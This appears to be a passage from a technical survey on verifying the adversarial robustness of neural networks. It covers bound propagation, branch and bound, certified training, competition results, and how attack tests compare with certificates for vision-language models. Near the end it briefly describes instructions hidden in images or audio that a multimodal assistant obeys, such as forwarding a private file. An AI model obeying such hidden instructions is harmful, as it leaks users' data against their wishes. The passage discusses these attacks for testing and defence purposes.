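Bound-based certificates apply to the network itself, need no random sampling, and work directly with the ℓ∞ budgets common in image attacks. Smoothing certificates instead apply to a vote over noisy copies of the input. To produce a bound-based certificate, the verifier computes a range that contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set. This range may be too wide, so the verifier may overestimate the worst-case loss. If every output in the range gives the correct answer, no allowed attack can succeed.

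### Interval bound propagation

The simplest of these methods is interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used to train robust networks. It gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit, starting with the pixels and working forward layer by layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b. If the inputs lie within r of the values μ, the outputs lie within r′ of μ′, where

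$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The linear model in the first section followed the same rule. Many networks then apply a ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Its output never falls when its input rises, so the verifier simply applies it to both limits. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the whole calculation takes only two forward passes through the network.

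Intervals lose information when several values depend on the same input. Take a model whose answer is correct whenever this score is positive:

$$f(x)=0.15-\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x),\qquad -0.1\le x\le 0.1$$

Each ReLU term ranges from 0 to 0.1. The interval method subtracts both maxima and gets a lowest score of −0.05, so it can't certify the model. But the two terms can't both reach 0.1, because they always add up to the absolute value of x, which is at most 0.1. The true minimum is therefore 0.05, and no attack exists.

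Splitting the range of x at zero fixes the proof. If x is zero or more, relu(−x) is zero and the intervals give 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. If x is zero or less, relu(x) is zero and the result is the same. The two halves cover every allowed x, so the model has a certificate.

### Keeping track of shared inputs

More precise methods record how each value depends on the inputs. One method uses zonotopes, which express values as sums of shared unknowns that each range from −1 to 1. An example in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) has two values between 0 and 2, written as 1 − e₁/2 − e₃/2 and 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2. Interval bounds place their sum between 0 and 4, but with the zonotope the e₁ terms cancel, so the bounds narrow to 1 and 3.

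CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z can range from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, then

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{relu}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

For the score f, the upper lines are 0.5x + 0.05 and −0.5x + 0.05. They add up to 0.1 for every x, so CROWN gets the exact minimum of 0.05 without splitting anything.

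It isn't always exact. Consider a second score over the same range of x:

$$h(x)=0.06-\mathrm{relu}(x)+2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-0.05)$$

The true minimum is 0.01, at x = 0.05. The second ReLU raises the score, so the verifier needs a line below it and may choose the slope α. With α = 0 the lowest guaranteed score is −0.04. The best slope, 0.25, gives −0.015, which still isn't enough. (A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.)

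### Branch and bound

Splitting h at x = 0 completes the proof. When x ≤ 0, both ReLUs are zero and the score is 0.06. When x ≥ 0, relu(x) equals x, and a lower bound of slope 0.5 on the other ReLU gives h ≥ 0.06 − x + (x − 0.05) = 0.01.

Branch and bound automates this case splitting. If the verifier's bound is too weak, it picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and bounds the two cases separately. It proves the cases it can and splits the rest again, until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time. The α,β-CROWN verifier combines this search with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor. The β stands for adjustable multipliers that incorporate the conditions of each split into the bound.

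With n undecided ReLUs there may be 2ⁿ cases, so the order of splitting matters. Davis et al. (2026) found that trying out candidate splits in advance consistently shortened verification in two tools, including α,β-CROWN.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a yearly competition that suggest how much branching adds. One entry, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic and runs PGD and then α-CROWN with no branching. On ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. On a set of malware classifiers, they proved 120 and 121.

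### What the hardness result implies

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The verifier has to decide whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits, which is as hard as solving arbitrary logical formulas.

This is because a network can encode a logical formula. Each input between 0 and 1 represents a statement, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The expression x − relu(2x − 1) is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out values in between. The expression relu(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if a, b and c are all false, and 0 if at least one is true. A method that could always decide quickly whether some input makes all such terms zero could therefore quickly solve any formula made of "a or b or c" conditions.

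Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. This also means that no fast attack is guaranteed to find every error in every network.

However, it concerns the hardest cases and doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Reluplex itself exploits this. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm lets the inputs and outputs of ReLUs disagree temporarily, repairs them as it goes, and often finishes without splitting many of them. Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes each. Four tools also solved all 100 networks in a test set built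 from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables.

The theorem also does not apply to methods that may answer "undecided". Interval bounds are always fast to compute, but on an ordinary network they are usually too loose to prove anything.

### Training on the upper bound

A defender can choose weights that make the bounds tight. For one image, the possible losses are in this order:

$$L(\theta;\,\hat x,y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in\mathcal S(x)}L(\theta;\,x',y)\;\le\;\overline L(\theta;\,x,y)$$

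Here x̂ is the altered image that an attack found and L̄ is the loss computed from the bounds. Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, which may leave the middle high, whereas certified training lowers the right-hand side, which the middle can't exceed. To compute L̄, the method combines the lowest possible score for the correct category with the highest possible scores for all the others. If L̄ is below about 0.69, the correct category has a probability above one half for every allowed change, so the image has a certificate.

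Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained this way adapt until the normally weak interval bounds become tight. Training has to start gently, and *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation* describes a schedule that begins with the ordinary loss and a small budget, then raises the budget and the weight of the interval loss until the two losses have equal weight. Results are sensitive to the schedule, and finding a good one for a new dataset can take many experiments.

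Certified training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Any robust model has to ignore some fine detail, but certified training also penalises models that are robust but hard to prove robust. The score f, for example, is robust to every allowed change, but its interval bound is negative, so training would alter it. Multiplying both ReLU terms by 0.7 raises the bound to 0.01, but the model then responds 30% less to x, even where x helps to identify the picture.

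This drawback may be avoidable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theorems stating that some network can approximate a given function and also have nearly exact interval bounds. But that network is likely to be exponentially large, and the theorems don't show that training would find it.

Ladner and colleagues include recent figures for networks trained with a mix of attack-based and interval losses. The verifier α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

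| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the same architecture's ordinary accuracy by 26 points. Networks without robust training routinely exceed 90% on CIFAR-10. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one at 2/255, but it isn't necessarily less robust, because the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided. Timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing across the six networks in the full comparison.

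### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, as it had in 2025. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Its results on five sets of networks show how little the number of parameters says about difficulty.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
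| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ImageNet images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network, VGG-16, was one of the easiest to verify, but in some of its 18 properties the attacker can change only one pixel. In others the attacker can change every pixel, and Ladner and colleagues don't state the budgets. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tasks, had removed images that plain CROWN could certify, so those rows understate what the verifier can do on a typical image.

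Budgets can also be too small to matter in practice. In a test of image classifiers for indoor robots, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties, but the allowed camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A programming error can make a claimed proof wrong, so the VNN-COMP organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. They also include networks with planted counterexamples that PGD struggles to find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that every case in the 2025 set had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably meant a bug. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 cases, while SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find them, found none. The organisers penalised one of α,β-CROWN's results on this set and eight from another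 leading tool, NeuralSAT.

### Attention layers and text

CLIP and LLaVA are built largely from transformers, whose attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input. Bounds on such products loosen quickly. For example, if x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, x times x lies between 0 and 0.01, but bounding the two factors separately gives −0.01 to 0.01. Attention also applies a softmax, which needs its own bounds.

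The vision transformers in the competition are therefore tiny. They have two or three layers, classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and use a simpler kind of normalisation than usual. At a budget of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases. A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200, but this result needs checking because ACT had ten results penalised elsewhere. The test set also may not expose a faulty verifier, because the α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed this task, had removed most images with known adversarial examples.

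For transformers that read text, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) names DeepT, a certification method from 2021. The competition's text task does not verify a transformer. A language model first turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers, and the verifier then checks only a small classifier on a box that contains those lists. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples for the other 662. A proof may not cover a new paraphrase, which can fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

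### Multimodal systems

*COMMIT* (2024) claims to be the first certification framework for systems that fuse several sensors, such as the cameras and laser scanners in self-driving cars. It covers semantic transformations, such as rotating or shifting an object, rather than separate changes to every pixel. It found that current fusion models were more robust than single-sensor models, and that the design of the fusion step affected robustness. But COMMIT builds on randomised smoothing, so its certificates aren't deterministic proofs.

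The 2026 competition included one network labelled multimodal, with 50 cases. Both tools with results on it found counterexamples in all 50, so neither produced a certificate. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the network or the allowed changes, so the result is weak evidence about multimodal models in general.

None of the networks they do describe is a current vision-language model, so the competition provides no end-to-end proof for one. CLIP would be the easier target. With fixed captions, the correct caption y scores higher than another caption k whenever (t_y − t_k)·φ(x) is positive, where t_y and t_k are the captions' normalised embeddings and φ(x) is the image's. This expression is linear in φ(x), so the task amounts to verifying an image classifier. If the attacker may also replace one letter in a caption, the tester can cover joint attacks by repeating the check for each altered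 caption. The main obstacle is the size of the image encoder, which has hundreds of millions of parameters in the larger versions of CLIP.

For LLaVA, the verifier would also have to compute bounds through a language model with 7 billion parameters, more than 90,000 times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition's image-classification test. Each word the model generates becomes part of its next input, so the verifier would have to account for every continuation that the bounds allow. The tester would also have to define precisely which answers count as wrong.

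## Attack results and certificates compared

Attacks give an upper bound on true robust accuracy and certificates give a lower one. Researchers can measure the gap only when both bounds use the same images and the same budget. The best-studied case is CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. Those results come from image-only models, and no multimodal model has figures of comparable quality.

### CIFAR-10 at two budgets

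RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In June 2024, *MeanSparse* raised the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 from 71.07% to 72.08%, though newer entries may have passed it. Figures for 2/255 are rarer, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 73.62% under AutoAttack for a small network.

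| Budget | Evidence | Accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AutoAttack | 73.6% | 88.6% | June 2026 |
| 2/255 | Certificate | 66.0% | 83.5% | 2026 |
| 8/255 | AutoAttack | 72.1% | about 93% | June 2024 |
| 8/255 | Certificate | 40.4% | 54.8% | 2022 |

The 66.0% comes from the competition report by Ladner and colleagues and is slightly above the 65.08% that Melis and colleagues reach with their own method. The 40.4% belongs to SortNet, a 2022 network that still has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison. SortNet's category scores can't change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the correct category's score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, no change within the budget can reverse the order, so a single run of the network gives a certificate. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better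 Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that networks of this type improve with extra generated training images, so 40.4% may not be the highest value either.

The gap between the attack results and the certificates is 7.6 percentage points at 2/255 and 31.7 at 8/255. The smaller gap is misleading because the table has no large network at 2/255. Every change within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so the *MeanSparse* network must be at least as robust at 2/255 as at 8/255. It would probably score well above 73.6% at 2/255.

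At 8/255, accuracy on ordinary images differs even more, by about 38 points, and SortNet gets 45% of these images wrong. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 lose 4.8 to 7.8 points compared with ordinarily trained models of the same architecture.

### Where the gap comes from

Melis and colleagues attacked and certified the same networks, which helps to separate weak models from weak proofs. They first trained a seven-layer network, the teacher, on PGD attacks. They then trained a student with the same architecture to minimise

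$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(\hat x)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

P_t(x) contains the teacher's probabilities for the original image, P_s(x̂) contains the student's for the attacked image, and KL measures how far apart they are. L_IBP is the loss computed from interval bounds, and α sets its weight. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, while the interval loss keeps it easy to certify.

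| Network and test | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, AutoAttack (*MeanSparse*) | – | 72.1% |
| Teacher, AutoAttack | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| Student, AutoAttack | 68.4% | 36.7% |
| Student, certificate | 65.1% | 35.8% |

At a budget of 8/255, accuracy falls by 36.2 points from the top of the table to the bottom. Moving from the large network to the small teacher accounts for 30.1 points, though the large network probably also had more training data. Certified training accounts for another 5.3. Only 0.9 points come from images that AutoAttack could not break and the verifier could not certify. Such images make up 3.3 points at 2/255, but only 0.02 points on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.1 (98.55% accuracy under attack, 98.53% certified).

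Loose proofs have a much larger indirect effect, because they lead defenders to use a small network when they can't certify the large one. The verifier α,β-CROWN couldn't certify even the teacher on any of the first ten test images, with 1,000 seconds for each. De Palma tried to certify 500 images, with up to 600 seconds for each. His attack-trained networks had 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 but only 1.2% certified accuracy. At 8/255, the figures were 41.6% and 0.0%.

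Most of the teacher's undecided images are probably robust. On the student at 8/255, where the proofs provide a check, AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy was within a percentage point of the true value. But training on interval bounds may also make a network easier to attack thoroughly, so AutoAttack could be missing more adversarial examples on the teacher.

Attacks and certificates can also rank defences differently. Melis and colleagues trained De Palma's method, CC-Dist, and their own with the same teacher and tested both with the same verifier at 2/255. CC-Dist had 70.0% under AutoAttack and 59.8% certified, and their own method had 68.4% and 65.2%. Either network could have the higher true robust accuracy, since one lies between 59.8% and 70.0% and the other between 65.2% and 68.4%. (In De Palma's own runs, CC-Dist averaged 64.4% certified, so the set-up matters too.)

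The weight α produces a similar conflict. On TinyImageNet, lowering α raised accuracy under attack, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. A defender who chose α from attack results alone would tend to get a network that current verifiers can't certify.

### Evidence for multimodal models

For CLIP and LLaVA, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy usually means little, because the two figures refer to different perturbation sets and often different models. The smoothed safety filter of Delattre and colleagues is an exception, because they attacked the same filter they had certified. The table compares what each kind of evidence can support, with an example of each.

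| Evidence | Claim | Perturbation set | Model | Confidence | Cost | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step procedure | JPEG and a grammar checker keep about 50% retrieval accuracy (Sun and colleagues) | Image and text changes, but only those the listed attacks tried | Base model with the defence | None about untried attacks | One run for each pair of attack and defence | A better allowed attack |
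| Adaptive attack | ATAC keeps at most 7.7% (Su and Balogh) | Images within 4/255 | Base model with the defence | Certain for every image broken | 0.65 seconds per image, plus the work of designing the attack | Only a faulty test, such as an attack that exceeds the budget |
| Adversarial training | LLaVA keeps 30.2% accuracy on questions (Malik and colleagues) | Images within 8/255 | Base model with new weights | None about untried attacks | About nine times normal training time with ten-step PGD | A better allowed attack |
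| Smoothing | No allowed change alters CLIP's vote (Nirala and colleagues) | Images within an ℓ2 radius | Smoothed model | Chosen by the tester, for example 99.9% per image | 67 seconds per image | Allowed attacks that change the vote more often than the stated error rate permits |
| Bound propagation | No allowed change alters the answer in 123 of 200 cases (Ladner and colleagues) | Images within 1/255 | Base model, a tiny vision transformer | Complete, if the software is correct | Often minutes per image, even for small networks | One allowed counterexample |

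An adaptive attack can show only that a model is weak, and a stronger attack would confirm this. A claim that a defence keeps some level of accuracy under attack is much easier to overturn, as re-evaluations since 2018 have shown. A certificate doesn't depend on what attackers discover later, but it can fail if the proof or its software contains an error, or if the operator deploys a different model from the one certified.

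Supporters of certificates base their case on this permanence. Nirala and colleagues argue that testing may not be enough for deployment, because an attacker can build an adversarial image on a substitute model and use it against the target model. Delattre and colleagues say that medical imaging, robotics and autonomous systems need formal guarantees.

The main argument for attack testing is that it applies widely. Testers can attack a model with billions of parameters, or a closed product through its public interface, and they can pursue any goal they can recognise in the output. No bound-based certificate covers a system like LLaVA. Smoothing can certify such models, but if the attacker changes every pixel equally, a typical certified radius allows only about a tenth of the usual pixel budget. Smoothing also requires running the model many times for every answer.

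The disagreement is largely about what real attackers do. For example, a marketplace might screen sellers' photographs for banned goods. A certificate at 4/255 would be valuable if the photographs must still look normal to buyers, because sellers may then resort to tiny pixel changes. But if a seller can paste a misleading word across the photograph, they have no reason to use the attack that the certificate rules out.

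### Guarantees about a failure rate

A weaker guarantee than a certificate bounds how often a model fails on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. The distribution may describe natural inputs, such as photographs in random lighting, or attacks, such as suffixes from a known jailbreak method. The tester draws n cases independently and counts the failures. If there are none, then with confidence 1 − α the failure rate is at most

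$$1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

where α is now the accepted chance of error. With 300 cases and 95% confidence, the limit is just under 1%. The calculation works for a network of any size, because it uses only the answers.

The 2025 smoothing experiments on LLaVA by Seferis and colleagues rely on a bound of this type as a step towards a worst-case certificate. Their method counts how many noisy copies of an image lead to a harmless answer. If all 100 copies do, then with 99.9% confidence the unsmoothed LLaVA gives harmful answers on at most 6.7% of noisy copies of that image. With 1,000 copies the limit is 0.7%, and with 10,000 it is 0.07%. These limits hold only if the judge's labels are correct, and only for one image and prompt under one kind of noise. The guarantee against every change within a radius applies only to the smoothed model.

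Delattre and colleagues draw the same distinction when they discuss Knowledge Continuity, a 2024 method with probabilistic guarantees. The method measures how continuous a model's behaviour is in the space of its internal representations, but it doesn't rule out every attack within an explicit budget.

A low failure rate on random inputs can coexist with an attacker who always succeeds. Suppose a model fails on any image whose first colour value rises by more than 3.98 steps, and the budget is 4 steps:

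- A tester who draws the change at random between −4 and 4 sees a failure in 0.25% of cases.
- An attacker who sets the change to 4 succeeds every time.

The gap between attacks and random changes grows much larger with more inputs. In the first section's linear model, with 150,528 colour values and weights of about 0.001, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 could move the score by 2.4. Random changes within the same budget move it by a standard deviation of only about 0.0035. If the correct answer wins by a margin of 0.1, the attacker needs only 4% of the budget to cause an error. A random change would have to move the score by more than 28 standard deviations, so no feasible number of random tests would find an error.

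A failure-rate bound suits hazards that aren't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses, such as fog, dust or a slow network connection. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures this kind of failure rate for seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Their success rates were 79% to 97% in normal conditions and 40% to 63% under the benchmark's disturbances. On average, the models kept 33% of their normal success rate when something blocked part of the camera's view and 48% when their actions were delayed.

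Normal performance was a poor guide to performance under disturbance. The model CogACT succeeded slightly less often than AVA-VLA in normal conditions (94% against 95%) but more often with disturbances (58% against 50%). These averages depend on the benchmark's mix of disturbances, so a warehouse where shelves often block the camera would need its own estimate and confidence bound.

### Threats outside the perturbation set

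Neither a certificate for small pixel changes nor an attack within the same budget provides evidence about larger changes. For example, CLIP may answer "dog" for a picture of a cat if someone puts the word "dog" on it. If the word covers 1% of a 224 by 224 picture and changes each colour value there by half the brightness range, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 19, compared with an average image radius of about 3.8 in the joint smoothing experiments. A certificate like MMCert's, which counts altered patches, could cover the word if it fits within the permitted number of patches.

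Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models on inputs of this kind in an audit from April 2026. Six of the models were robust versions of CLIP, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. The others included ordinary CLIP, SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2. For classification, the audit used four collections of difficult images. One adds misleading digital text to ImageNet photographs. The other three, with the accuracies that Jia and colleagues quote, are:

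- RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading label physically attached. Robust CLIP classified 31.6% correctly.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs that standard ResNet-50 classifiers get wrong, although people recognise about 90% of them. Robust CLIP classified 34.2% correctly.
- The last collection has computer-generated animal pictures, made from prompts that a search procedure had selected to cause errors. Ordinary CLIP classified 38.3% correctly.

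Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP on both RTA-100 and ImageNet-A. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly every test, which Jia and colleagues tentatively attribute to more varied training data. Maps of the image regions that influenced each answer suggest why the attached labels cause errors. Ordinary CLIP's attention moved from the object to the writing. Robust CLIP's attention was spread more evenly, but the writing still affected it.

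The audit is good evidence that robustness to small pixel changes doesn't carry over to these images, but weaker evidence that adversarial training causes the loss. FARE trains on ImageNet, which is much narrower than CLIP's original data, and this alone could make unusual pictures harder to recognise. The audit didn't include encoders such as AdvXLCLIP, which were adversarially trained on web-scale data. Jia and colleagues give only one figure for robust CLIP on each of RTA-100 and ImageNet-A, so these numbers don't show how FARE and TeCoA differ.

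The animal pictures show how an attacker can search without an original image to stay close to. The search starts with 20 prompts for each animal and recombines and mutates them over eight generations. One resulting prompt might ask for two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day. Each prompt's score depends on how many of its pictures fool a classifier and how closely they still match a caption such as "a photo of a dog". The selected prompts fooled the classifier more than 84% of the time. This is again an inner maximisation, but over sentences, which an image generator turns into pictures. CLIP itself measures how well a picture matches its caption, so the search may have missed the pictures on which CLIP makes its worst errors.

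Natural changes in a scene can make a model fail without an attacker. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that robot-control models were most vulnerable to a different camera position or a different starting position of the robot. Rewording the instruction did less damage than most other changes, though success still fell by an average of 25 points. Further tests suggested that the models rely less on the instruction than expected and take cues from the scene instead. Passing text attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since a model that ignores its text input will pass many of them.

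Certificates can cover some natural changes if researchers can describe the change mathematically. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses text prompts to define changes in shape, size or style, and measures the extent of each change with a single number. The certificate is about whether the prediction stays the same as that number grows. The method needs no new data for each kind of change. But the guarantee covers the change as the prompts represent it, and real photographs may vary in other ways.

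Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 11 concern attacks on training, such as planting harmful examples in the data. To cover these attacks, a perturbation set would have to include altered training data as well as altered inputs.

Another 14 works concern control of the model's behaviour. In one such attack, the attacker hides an instruction in an image or a sound recording, and the model obeys it as if the user had typed it. The danger grows when the model can use tools. An assistant that reads a web page and can send email might forward a private file because of an instruction hidden in a picture on the page. A tester can build such a page and check whether the assistant forwards the file. A leak proves the weakness exists, but a test without one covers only that page. A certificate would need a perturbation set that includes every page an attacker could write, and a loss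 that depends on the assistant's whole sequence of actions.
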